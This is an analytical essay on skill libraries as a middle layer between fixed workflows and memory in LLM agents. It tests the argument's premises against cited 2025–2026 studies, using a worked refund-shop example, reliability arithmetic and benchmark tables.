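# Skill libraries between workflows and memory in LLM agents

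## The argument for skills as a middle layer

A skill is a reusable package of instructions, code or both that covers how to do a class of tasks and when the package applies. A skill library is a collection of skills an agent can choose from. Developers have two other common ways to give an agent know-how. They can fix the procedure in program code, called a workflow, or store information from earlier runs and give it to the agent later, called memory. Workflows are generally seen as reliable but rigid, and memory as adaptable but hard to keep within bounds. One argument for skill libraries is that they combine the reliability of workflows with the adaptability of memory.

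Current interest in skills dates from October 2025, when Anthropic introduced Agent Skills. The launch article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, defines a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file, plus any scripts and reference documents the author wants to add. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025. By August 2026, its rival Google Cloud was recommending the same pattern in *Agent skills*, as a lighter alternative to one massive block of standing instructions. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), traces the idea back decades to ACT-R and Soar, computer models of human cognition that stored procedures in a separate memory.

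### Why an agent starts from scratch

A language model can only produce text. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes an action, software called the harness carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The actions available to the model are its tools, each a single operation with fixed inputs and outputs, such as a search or a file write. The harness also assembles the model's input before each step, which must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A trajectory (often called a "trace" or "transcript") is the record of a whole run, including the agent's actions and what it observed.

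Nothing in this loop carries over to the next run by itself. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Phronix* that a model is stateless, keeping only what the harness puts back into its input, and that it samples its answer afresh on every call, so the same request can lead to a different series of steps. Jiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that has fixed the same common programming error a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

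*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) finds the two obvious ways of giving an agent procedures inadequate. If a developer pastes every procedure into the context, token use grows with the instructions, whether or not the task needs them. If a developer instead trains the procedures into the model, they go out of date, because an organization's tools and conventions change faster than developers retrain models.

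*Phronix* documents one such run. Devarajan and colleagues asked an agent (the Claude Code harness with OpenAI's gpt-5.5 as its model) to instrument a genomics program so that it would log its own file reads and writes. The agent succeeded after 50 calls and 2.84 million input tokens (words or pieces of words), but it left almost nothing that a second run could use. Of its 39 shell commands, 7 contained the name of a directory that existed only for that session and 13 read files from a temporary path, and the agent saved none of them as a script. It had learned that the logging tool needed an extra compiler setting, but this was recorded only in a transcript that disappeared with the session. The finished program also had 6 of 11 decisions wrong, and a second run could easily have made the same mistakes. This is a single run, which Devarajan and colleagues chose to motivate their own system,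 but it shows how much work an agent may have to repeat when it starts from scratch.

### One refund, four ways

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. In a correct run, the agent finds the order, checks it against the refund policy, pays the customer, and records the payment.

In free generation, the agent gets the customer's message, the tools and a general instruction to be helpful, and it makes a new plan on every run. On Monday it goes through the four steps in order. On Tuesday a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, and the agent pays as soon as it has found the order, then looks up the policy. On Wednesday it does not record the payment.

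In a workflow, a programmer writes the four steps as code. The model may read the message and pull out the order number, but the code fixes the sequence, so payment can't come before the policy check. If someone asks for a refund on an order paid half by card and half by voucher, and the programmer never wrote a branch for that, the program stops or refunds the wrong amount.

**Memory.** The harness keeps notes from earlier runs and adds to the context any that resemble the new request. For the voucher order, the agent finds a note from March in which a manager approved store credit for the voucher part, and does the same. It may also find a note about a late refund that the manager allowed once to calm an angry customer, and treat that exception as general policy.

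The library holds a refund skill whose text gives the four steps in order and explains what to do about vouchers. The skill includes a script that calculates the amount and issues the payment only if it has a result from the policy check. The model reads a one-line description, decides that the skill fits, loads it and follows it. The model still has to decide whether "broken" counts as damage under the policy. It could also bypass the script by using the ordinary payment tool, unless the harness removes that tool.

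### The five premises

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Workflows are reliable because code fixes the next step, and they are rigid for the same reason.
2. Memory lets an agent adapt, but nothing limits what the system stores or what the model does with it.
3. A skill limits what the model generates while leaving the model to decide when to use it.
4. A skill turns stored experience into steps that an agent can carry out.
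5. So a skill library makes an agent more reliable than memory does and more adaptable than a workflow does.

No single text seems to make the whole argument. Its claims come from several texts, and people who hold one of them do not always hold the others.

Premise 1 has the widest support. Anthropic's December 2024 guidance for developers defines workflows as systems in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process. Spring's *Building Effective Agents*, documentation for a software framework, says that workflows often give better predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, clearly supports the part of the premise about rigidity. It says that turning a step into code gives more control over how the agent reuses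 it, but the code can break when the site changes. A step in plain language survives the change but gives weaker control.

On premise 2, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) describes memory as a mechanism that lets agents adapt across tasks. El Hattami and colleagues complain that experience retrieved from memory remains "advisory", meaning that it steers what the model writes but the system neither executes nor verifies it. The claim that "nothing limits what the system stores" is too strong in general, because Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a long review of the software around models, describe memory systems with explicit operations for consolidating and forgetting. The premise's other claim, about what the model does with a memory, is harder to rebut.

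The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Zhou and colleagues describe the change as "from generation to composition", meaning that the agent assembles its behavior from components that someone has already validated instead of improvising each step. Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF files that includes a script to extract every form field. Because the script is ordinary code, it does the same thing each time. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) objects that retrieved skills, like retrieved memories, are just more input to a language model "that still decides each step".

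The objection looks right for a skill that consists only of text, which seems to differ from a well-written memory only in degree. A skill that includes code answers the objection better, because the model cannot alter the refund calculation while the script is running. But Anthropic says that Claude runs such code "at its discretion", so the limit in premise 3 holds only if the model picks the skill and runs its code.

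*Externalization in LLM Agents* again gives the clearest statement of premise 4. Memory holds the evidence of earlier runs, and a skill begins when the system promotes some of that evidence into an explicit procedure. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classifies skills as a kind of memory but gives them the same job of turning stored insights into "verifiable procedures". *Learning to Remember* (2026), a review of memory mechanisms, warns that a procedure drops the evidence that justified it, so a lucky shortcut can end up in the library as a general method. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-to-Skill*, point out that records of past runs may lack rare steps that matter for safety. If all fifty refunds on record fell inside the return period, a skill built from them may well contain no instruction for refusing one.

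Premise 4 also has a simpler problem. Zhou and colleagues note that writing by hand is still the most common and most stable way to create skills. A handwritten skill contains its author's experience and doesn't draw on any agent's trajectories. The success of such skills is therefore weak evidence that agents can turn their own experience into working procedures.

Premise 5 is a conclusion, and several authors directly state the part about reliability. Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill people have verified in several contexts is better than a plan the agent improvises, for the same reason that a tested library function is better than code written inline. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, assign high-level reasoning to the agent and reliable execution to the skills. Anthropic's *Skills explained* recommends skills for specialized tasks that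 an agent should perform "consistently and efficiently". *Externalization in LLM Agents*, however, cautions that putting expertise into skills does not guarantee reliability, because a skill can become outdated, fit the task poorly or interact unsafely with another skill.

### In the middle of what?

"Middle layer" has two meanings here. The first is a position in an agent's architecture. *Externalization in LLM Agents* says skills "sit between memory and action", and *Workflow-to-Skill* describes them as a "procedural layer" between the general instructions for a task and the agent's concrete operations. In that architecture, memory stores facts, tools expose single operations, and skills describe how to combine the operations for a recurring task. The second meaning, used in Premise 5, is a position on a scale with workflows at the reliable end and memory at the adaptable end. The first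 meaning does not imply the second, because a component can sit between memory and action and still be less reliable than either a workflow or a good memory.

A table in the survey by Badhe and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of workflows, memory and skills. In the table, a workflow is a fixed graph of steps that a scheduler starts and a developer can verify before use. Episodic memory, the record of particular past runs, persists between sessions but consists only of traces and executes nothing. Skills also persist, but they start when the agent's situation calls for them, run code outside the model and combine with one another during a run. The table doesn't include the complaint that memory is unbounded. It gives workflows a clear advantage in verification, since a developer can verify a skill only partially before an agent uses it.

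Premise 5 is only that skills are more reliable than memory and more adaptable than workflows. Skills may still be less reliable than workflows, so they may not be reliable enough for a shop that needs every payment to follow a policy check.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Suppose the shop tests its agent on a set of refund requests. The usual statistic is the average pass rate, the share of attempts that pass an automated test. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, and one way to measure it is the chance that several runs all succeed.

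Agents with the same average pass rate can differ widely in how often they get all three runs of a request right. For example, two agents could both average 60%, with Agent A always solving the same 60% of requests and failing the rest, and Agent B having a 60% chance on every request. Agent A gets all three runs right on 60% of requests, while Agent B, if its runs are independent, does so on 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. In general, if *p* is an agent's chance of success on a request, the average pass rate is the mean of *p* over all requests and the three-run figure is the mean of *p*³. For any agent that averages 60%, the three-run figure is between 21.6% and 60%.

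Agent A is much easier for the shop to manage, because staff can find out which requests it fails on, such as voucher orders, and handle those themselves. Agent B can fail on any request. Suppose a skill raises B's chance of success to 70% on every request. Its average is now ten points above A's, but it gets all three runs right only 34.3% of the time. El Hattami and colleagues report average success and consistency separately for their own system. It had a 53.7% success rate in a single round on a web benchmark, and it still solved 91.7% of its initially solved tasks over three re-runs.

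Adherence is the share of a skill's applicable requirements, including their order, that a run satisfies. Say the refund skill has five: the four steps, and the rule that payment comes after the check. An agent that does everything but pays first meets four of the five, or 80%. It may still pass a test that looks only at the final state of the environment, because the money went to the right customer and the record is in place. Anthropic calls this final state the outcome of a run. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent reports. Checking the outcome is a sensible guard against agents that announce success too early, but to catch the early payment, someone has to check the trajectory. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models before release, reviewed almost 6,400 transcripts of its own test runs because average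 pass rates leave out how agents behave and fail.

The reasoning behind premise 3 is mainly about consistency and adherence. Zhou and colleagues say that agents rederive long procedures on each run, which creates "a variance problem", and that skills remedy it. But as evidence that skills are reliable, Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. The average pass rate doesn't measure consistency, and it can rise even if an agent is unpredictable in the way agent B is. A consistent agent can also be wrong. If the refund skill still contains last year's return period, an agent that follows it perfectly will turn away the same customers every time.

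## What fixed workflows guarantee and where they fail

Under Premise 1, workflows are reliable because code fixes the next step, and rigid for the same reason. *Agentic Systems* (Bousetouane, 2025), a guide to agents for particular industries, makes both claims but gives no data. Simple arithmetic shows when each claim matters, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare fixed workflows with agents that choose their own steps.

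### Who decides the next step

A workflow may call a model many times, but after each call, program code picks the next step by a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. In a free agent, the model's output determines the next action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses this distinction from Anthropic's 2024 essay. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), which argues that loops and branches belong in code, describes letting the model choose the next step as "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution".

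Routing is a borderline case. A model labels the incoming request and the code branches on the label, so the model chooses the path, but only from those the programmer wrote. Anthropic also counts it as a workflow when a central model splits a task into subtasks during the run. Under the definition used here, that step is an agent inside a workflow, because the code doesn't specify the subtasks. Workflow memory isn't a workflow, because the model reads a past procedure as text and still picks each step.

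The code's guarantees hold for every run. In the refund workflow, no run pays before the policy check or skips the record, and every run ends if each loop has a limit. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) cites such guarantees as its reason for choosing a workflow. In its workflow, a second run on the same software project repeats the steps and tasks of the first, and only what the model writes in each call can vary. An interrupted run can resume without repeating finished work, and a script, not the model, computes every number in the results.

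The code does not guarantee correct judgment inside a step that calls the model. The refund workflow always runs the policy check, but if a model has to decide whether "arrived broken" counts as damage and gets it wrong, the code passes the wrong answer to the payment step. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measures this type of failure in a fixed sequence where one model reviewed a case and handed it over to another step, which acted on it. Binding constraints still lost their force at the handover in 2.9% of cases with GPT-5.4 and in 70.4% with the worst model configuration. Some configurations then took a forbidden action in about half of all cases. A programmer could prevent this by storing the constraint as a value that code checks before acting, but only if the constraint can be stated that exactly.

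### The case for fixing steps

Suppose a task requires *n* decisions about what to do next. If a free agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the decisions are independent, and any wrong decision makes the run fail, then the agent succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.97 and twelve decisions, that is about 0.69, so the agent fails in almost a third of its runs. To succeed in 98% of them, it would have to get each decision right about 99.8% of the time.

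If code takes over nine of the twelve decisions, the model makes only three, and the chance of success rises to 0.97³, or 0.91. *LLM-as-Code* gives the example of fetching a list of web pages. A loop in code fetches each page once, while a model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. *LLM-as-Code* calls this failure structural and says that better models won't remove it. This is correct about guarantees, because any *p* below 1 leaves some chance of failure, but less convincing about average success rates. At *p* = 0.999, an agent that makes all twelve decisions itself succeeds 98.8% of the time, which may be better than a workflow whose remaining model calls are less accurate.

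Agents can notice and repair their errors, which is the main thing the formula leaves out. If an agent catches and fixes half of its wrong decisions before they do harm, its effective accuracy per decision rises from 0.97 to 0.985, and its chance of success over twelve decisions rises from 0.69 to 0.83. If it catches and fixes 80%, its chance of success is 0.93.

*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes repairs of this sort by two coding agents, which came across three mismatches in a signal-detection pipeline they were running on simulated telescope data. Claude Code corrected all three without stopping, while Codex diagnosed each one, patched the script and restarted the affected stage. On a test based on an office-skills exam in *Mind the Gap* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 32.6 points higher as an agent that could run and repair its work than when it had to answer in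 one turn. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 16.4 points. The agents also had more tools, so repair accounts for only part of the gain.

Agents don't always take the chance to correct errors. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, tested an agent that looks up documents before it answers a question and can repeat the search if the results are poor. It searched again on only 10% of queries, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. Some errors can't be undone. An agent that pays a refund before it reads the policy may notice the mistake only after the customer has the money.

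Independence is a doubtful assumption too. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) points out that small variations in a model's output can send two runs down different paths. One mistake may also lead to several more. If mistakes cluster in a few runs while average accuracy stays at 97% per decision, more runs are free of mistakes than if the mistakes were independent. In the extreme case, 3% of runs contain all the mistakes and the other 97% succeed. The figure of 0.69 is best read as an illustration of how quickly errors can accumulate.

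### What a fixed procedure leaves uncovered

A workflow works only on the cases its author provided for. If it covers a share *c* of all cases and succeeds on a share *s* of those, its overall success rate is *c* × *s*. With 80% coverage and 98% success on covered cases, this is 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, better than the free agent's 0.69. If conditions change and coverage falls to 65%, the rate drops to 0.65 × 0.98 = 0.637, which is worse than the free agent's, assuming the agent does equally well on covered and uncovered cases. The two rates are equal at about 71% coverage. The workflow can fall behind in this way while still succeeding on 98% of the cases it was written for.

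Suppose a woman returns a coffee machine that her brother bought for her. She gives the order number, the workflow confirms that the order is inside the return period, and the code refunds the card on file, so her brother gets the money. The workflow checked the order before paying and recorded both steps, as guaranteed, but its author had assumed that the person asking for a refund is the person who paid. An agent without a fixed workflow might notice that the names differ and ask who should get the money. If the shop then opens a gift registry, these once-rare returns become common, and the workflow's coverage falls even though the code hasn't changed.

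*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) documents such a fall in coverage. Agentless, a workflow for repairing software, first locates the fault and then writes a fix. Its first step relied on a Python parser, and it solved none of the problems in JavaScript projects. Swapping in a standard JavaScript parser didn't help. After researchers worked for 15 hours on a custom parser, Agentless solved 3.1% of the problems with GPT-4o and 6.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, solved 12.0% and 12.2% with the same models, using an editing interface designed for Python.

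### Handing uncovered cases to an agent

A workflow can pass the cases it doesn't cover to a free agent. With the same numbers as before, the workflow succeeds on 0.784 of all cases and the agent on 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.138, for a total of 0.922. Even at 65% coverage, the total is about 0.88, still well above what either design achieves alone. This combination is the strongest rival to a skill library, so a skill library has to be compared with it as well as with a workflow alone.

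The calculation holds only if the system always recognizes an uncovered case. If it recognizes only half of them, the total falls from 0.922 to 0.853. Sending a covered case to the agent also lowers the total, because the chance of success drops from 98% to 69%.

Ferrazzi and colleagues measured both mistakes in systems that had to decide whether a query belonged to their subject. On questions about finance and English grammar, a router trained on examples and a free agent did very well. On factual claims about any topic, the router accepted 84% of the queries that belonged and about 8% of those that didn't (calculated from the published scores). The agent wrongly accepted only about 3%, but it also rejected half of the queries that belonged. If the refund system made these mistakes at the same rates, its total would be about 0.88 with the router and 0.80 with the agent.

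The real task is probably harder than this test, because a model had written the out-of-scope queries to be plainly off topic, such as questions about cooking and travel. The gift return looks like an ordinary refund request, so the workflow processes it without raising an error. To detect that the workflow doesn't cover this case, the system would need an assumption that the author never wrote down. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) found the same problem in a different setting: people can rarely list every possible error beforehand, and a model gives no warning about a gap it hasn't detected.

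The shop could run the workflow only when certain conditions hold, such as the name on the request matching the name on the order. This would catch the gift return, but only if someone had thought to compare names. It would also send more ordinary refunds to the agent, such as those from customers who have changed their surname. Anthropic's essay recommends routing only where a model or a conventional classifier can sort the inputs accurately. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of systems that search documents, reports that the field still lacks a routing method that uses fewer resources than it saves and is more accurate than treating every query alike.

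The quality of the model that makes the decision also matters. *ControlScope* (2026) started from fixed programs that solved 13 of 20 tasks and let a second model revise them. With a reviewer that reasoned at length, the system solved 15 or 16 tasks. With a faster reviewer it solved between 10 and 13, so giving the weaker model control never improved on the fixed programs and sometimes lowered the score. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that adding a fallback can hurt performance.

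Two other assumptions behind 0.922 are optimistic. Uncovered cases are likely to be stranger than covered ones, so the agent may get fewer than 69% of them right. It may also take over too late, after the workflow has paid the wrong person. When the agent handles a case, the code no longer guarantees that the policy check comes first. The shop can restore that guarantee by building the check into the payment tool. Anthropic's essay suggests a similar division of labor for customer support, in which an agent handles the conversation and programs handle actions such as refunds.

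### Fixed workflows against free agents

Workflows help most clearly on tasks with a written procedure. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) introduces JourneyBench, which contains 703 simulated customer-service conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent received the whole procedure in a single prompt. In the other system, code read each tool result, chose the next step and gave the model only that step's instructions and tools. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. GPT-4o averaged 0.717 with code in control and 0.564 with the single prompt.

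When the customer supplied everything and all the tools worked, the workflow and the free agent both scored 0.87. When a tool failed, the workflow scored 0.857 and the free agent 0.511, because the agent often carried on as if nothing had happened. The procedure provided for tool failures, so the workflow did not show the brittleness usually expected of workflows. Balaji and colleagues generated every test case from the same procedure that the code followed, so coverage was 100% by design and the experiment measured only the success rate on covered cases.

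*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested newer models on simulated airline, retail and telecom support. In its hybrid system, the agent still chooses its actions, but before each reply to the customer, a second model call compares the conversation with a graph of the company's policy and gives the agent the first step it has not yet completed. Code stores the position in the graph. With GPT 5.4, the share of tasks solved in all four runs rose from 19% to 61% in telecom and from 46% to 62% in airline, but only from 60% to 61% in retail. The gain was largest in telecom, where requirements about the order of steps make up 54% of the policy, compared with less than 5% in the other two.

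In a subset of the telecom tasks, Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed a valid procedure. The free agent reached the right outcome by a valid route in 17.5% of runs, and the guided agent in 56.2%. Showing the agent the graph without the second model and the stored position was much less effective. The share of tasks solved in all four runs rose from 25% to 32.5% in telecom and fell from 57.5% to 35% in retail.

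Some large gains from workflows have little to do with whether the workflow or the model chooses the next step. *StructureClaw* (2026) tested nine model configurations on structural-engineering tasks. With its specialized workflow switched on, success rose from 22.0% to 82.9%, and the share of scenarios solved in all three runs rose from 14.0% to 67.3%. But the workflow also added engineering guidance and validation that the generic mode lacked. A general-purpose agent with the same engineering capabilities succeeded about as often but needed more tool calls and time, so in this case fixing the steps mainly saved effort.

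On open-ended tasks, workflows have no consistent lead. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems on 500 real software problems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agentless, the workflow, solved 50.8%, and two free agents solved 53.0% and 49.0%. On problems that people had fixed by changing several files, Agentless solved 18.3% and the agents 25.3% and 11.3%, so the agents differed more from each other than either did from the workflow.

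The designs failed in different ways. About half of Agentless's failures involved a mistake in locating the fault, and its fixed sequence did not let it return to that step. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that such workflows also struggle with repairs that take several rounds of changes. The free agents could return to earlier steps, but about half of their failures involved errors in testing and revising, where they sometimes repeated nearly the same edit.

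Ferrazzi and colleagues also found that neither a fixed document-search pipeline nor a free agent was better overall. The agent was better at rewording queries (a ranking score of 55.6 against 52.8), and the pipeline was better at putting the most useful documents first (49.5 against 43.9). The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens on average and took 1.5 times as long.

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) shows that whether a workflow outperforms a single agent can depend on the test. With the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a workflow generated by a language model scored 40.5% on questions about long documents, while a single agent scored 48.0%. On financial documents, the workflow scored 33.0% and the agent 38.0%. The workflow led by 39 points on a harder dataset that required the system to decide what to read and in what order. That dataset was built to need coordination,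 so the result shows that some tasks favor workflows but not how common those tasks are.

Less controlled comparisons can exaggerate the differences. In *Imaging-101* (2026), Claude Code solved 56.1% of 57 scientific imaging tasks, while the best model in a multi-agent pipeline solved 29.8%. But Claude Code could install any software it needed, and the pipeline could not.

### Whether better models have closed the gap

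If free agents make fewer wrong decisions as models improve, the advantage of fixing steps should shrink. Three studies each compare several models on a single test. Two are JourneyBench and the airline tasks. The third, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could choose a secret word and stay consistent with it during a game. In one version the model decided when to update its private notes, and in the other the updates followed a fixed sequence of steps. The table gives scores out of 100. The Hangman scores are for notes that are completely rewritten at each update.

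| Test | Model | Free agent | With workflow | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JourneyBench (Balaji and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 | 25.2 | 33.0 | 7.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.3 | 57.8 | 32.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 64.9 | 21.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 56.4 | 71.7 | 15.3 |
| Airline support, all four runs (Kang and colleagues) | GPT 5.4 | 46 | 62 | 16 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 68 | 20 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 78 | 6 |
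| Hangman (Baldelli and colleagues) | GPT-OSS 20B | 50 | 76 | 26 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 72 | 98 | 26 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 12 | 92 | 80 |
| | Qwen3 235B | 78 | 100 | 22 |

The airline results give some support to the idea that the gap is closing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best free agent and gained the least, even as a proportion of the tasks it had been failing. In JourneyBench, the gain also shrank as the free agent got better, except that the weakest model gained least of all. In Hangman, the larger GPT-OSS model gained exactly as much as the smaller one. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that the fixed pipeline and the free agent improved at similar rates as model size increased.

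None of these studies repeats its comparison over successive generations of the same model, which would be the most direct test. On open-ended software repair, free agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched fixed workflows, so there was little advantage left to lose. On long procedures with a required order, Kang and colleagues still measured a 42-point gain in telecom with GPT 5.4, a model from March 2026.

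## What agent memory adds and what is unbounded about it

The refund workflow gets the gift return wrong, and a free agent has to work out what to do from scratch. Memory should help, because the agent can look up how someone handled a similar case. Premise 2 is that memory does let an agent adapt this way, but that nothing limits what the system stores or what the model does with it.

### Writing, managing and reading

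A memory system works in a cycle. It writes during or after a run by selecting something from the trajectory and storing it. It manages the store by merging duplicates, correcting facts or deleting entries. In a later run, it reads by searching the store for entries that fit the new task and adding them to the model's context. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* calls these stages formation, evolution and retrieval. A system doesn't have to go through all three at every step. Some systems read only once, at the start of a task, and the simplest way to write is to append every observation unchanged.

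Entries also differ in content. An episode records what happened in one run, a fact is something the agent takes to be true, and a procedure is a way of acting. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, traces the split between episodes and facts to cognitive science in the 1970s, and that between facts and procedures to Soar and ACT-R. The refund agent might store the episode "on May 3 a woman returned a blender that was a wedding present, and the manager approved a gift card". It might also store the fact that the shop never exchanges vouchers for cash. From the episode it could derive a procedure, such as "if the person returning an item did not pay for it, offer a gift card", which looks a lot like a skill.

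### A remembered case

Suppose a man wants to return a coffee machine he won in a raffle, and the order number belongs to the raffle's organizer. The workflow has no branch for prizes, so it would refund the organizer. An agent with memory retrieves the blender episode, because in both cases the person returning the item isn't the person who paid. It then offers the man a gift card, without anyone having written a rule about raffles.

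The same resemblance can mislead the agent. If the next customer is an office assistant returning a printer her employer paid for, the blender episode still looks relevant, but the refund should go to the employer.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on tasks much like these. In their customer-support tasks, the agent learns something in one conversation, such as an agreed partial refund, and has to act on it in a later one. They checked that the amount appeared nowhere in the later conversation or in the initial database. Without memory, the agents succeeded on none of these tasks. On the easiest tasks, which needed only one fact, memory raised success to between 55% and 100%, depending on the type of memory and the subject. Agents without memory failed because the tasks were built to require information from an earlier conversation, so the result shows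 that memory can carry a needed fact from one run to another, but not how often real tasks need a fact from an earlier run.

Memory adds less on tasks an agent can solve without it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on eight sets of tasks, including household simulations, everyday apps and retail support. The agent averaged 79.5 without memory and between 80.3 and 81.7 with three published methods. On retail support, all three methods scored below the agent without memory, though most of those differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper's own system, WikiTrace, averaged 90.2, so the design of the memory mattered more than having one.

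### What "unbounded" could mean

The complaint in Premise 2 combines at least three claims: that the store can grow without limit, that a retrieved memory can influence the agent's next action but doesn't determine it, and that a wrong or outdated memory can keep affecting later runs.

Whether the store grows without limit depends on its design. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) notes that storage grows linearly as an agent keeps working. A deletion rule can cap that growth. Suppose an agent reads four entries per task, and after every 500 tasks the system deletes each entry that was read fewer than five times during those tasks. The 500 tasks involve 2,000 readings, so at most 400 entries can survive. If the system adds one entry per task, the store will never exceed 900 entries after the first deletion. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), however, lists "unbounded external storage" among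 the advantages of memory, because the context window is finite.

Memory that reaches the model as text is only advice by definition. In the notation of *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, slightly simplified, an agent chooses its action as *a* = *π*(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *o* is what it observes, *m* is the retrieved memory, *Q* is the task and *π* is the model's way of choosing, so the memory is one input among several. If a retrieved entry ran as code and determined the next step, the system would be using it as a small workflow.

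Bad memories have a lasting influence partly by definition, because a store that couldn't affect later runs wouldn't be a memory, and any system that writes imperfectly will sometimes store something false. How long a false entry survives and how often the agent sees it depend on the system's design.

### Advice that agents ignore

*The Compliance Trap* (2026) lists what an agent may do with a memory once it is in the context: follow it, ignore it, repeat it after circumstances have changed, or correct course after it has caused a wrong action. Mishra and Mishra measured how often agents ignore a correct memory. In their hardest tasks, a fact changed between conversations and the agent needed the latest version. A memory that searched by meaning retrieved the correct value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. The agent may have acted on it slightly more often, because the automatic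 check sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with agents' memories. When they emptied the records of past runs or swapped in records from unrelated tasks, success on most tests fell sharply. Doing the same to short lessons drawn from those runs, or replacing the lessons with meaningless characters, often hardly changed success. One of the systems used only such lessons. Removing them lowered its success, but corrupting them made little difference, so the lessons seem to have helped for some reason other than their content.

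An agent may also have good reason not to act on a memory. When Mishra and Mishra tried Claude Opus 4.8 on the refund tasks with full transcripts of earlier conversations, it succeeded only 75% of the time, while the three models in their main experiment always succeeded. In the failed runs, Opus recalled the refund amount correctly but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the amount was what the customer had said in earlier chats. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a shop worried about fraud might prefer it.

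### Performance as the store grows

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran the most direct test of memory growth. They used three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. Xiong and colleagues varied which new runs the system stored. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the final number of records in brackets.

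| New runs stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| All | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

Storing every run was worse than storing none for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. The size of the store alone can't explain this. In driving, the two filtered stores ended up almost equally large, but the agent's success rate was 14 points higher with the accurate filter. In medical records, even the crude filter nearly doubled accuracy while the store grew to almost 19 times its original size.

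In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a memory's size separately from the effect of its content. In 50 travel-planning scenarios, they gave an agent a memory containing a valid update to an earlier plan, which the agent adopted 84% of the time. They then added eight more entries of a chosen kind. When the agent searched its memory by matching words, adoption fell to 82% with unrelated entries, 50% with entries that repeated the old history, and 34% with entries that gave conflicting values for the same item. The agent saw only the three best matches, so the competing entries often displaced the update.

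Search by meaning was more sensitive to clutter, with unrelated entries alone lowering adoption to 66% and repeated history lowering it to 38%. But in both kinds of search, the content of the added entries mattered more than their number.

A growing memory store can also help. In the *MemGuard* (2026) experiments, a single store grew over a series of tasks without a reset, and an agent using an existing memory method gradually overtook the agent without memory. A version that also kept the results of automatic checks pulled further ahead in the later tasks.

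### How errors spread and facts go stale

Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong. To isolate the effect, they repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. A gap between the two versions appeared immediately. It kept widening when the system stored every run or used the crude filter, but closed when the filter was accurate.

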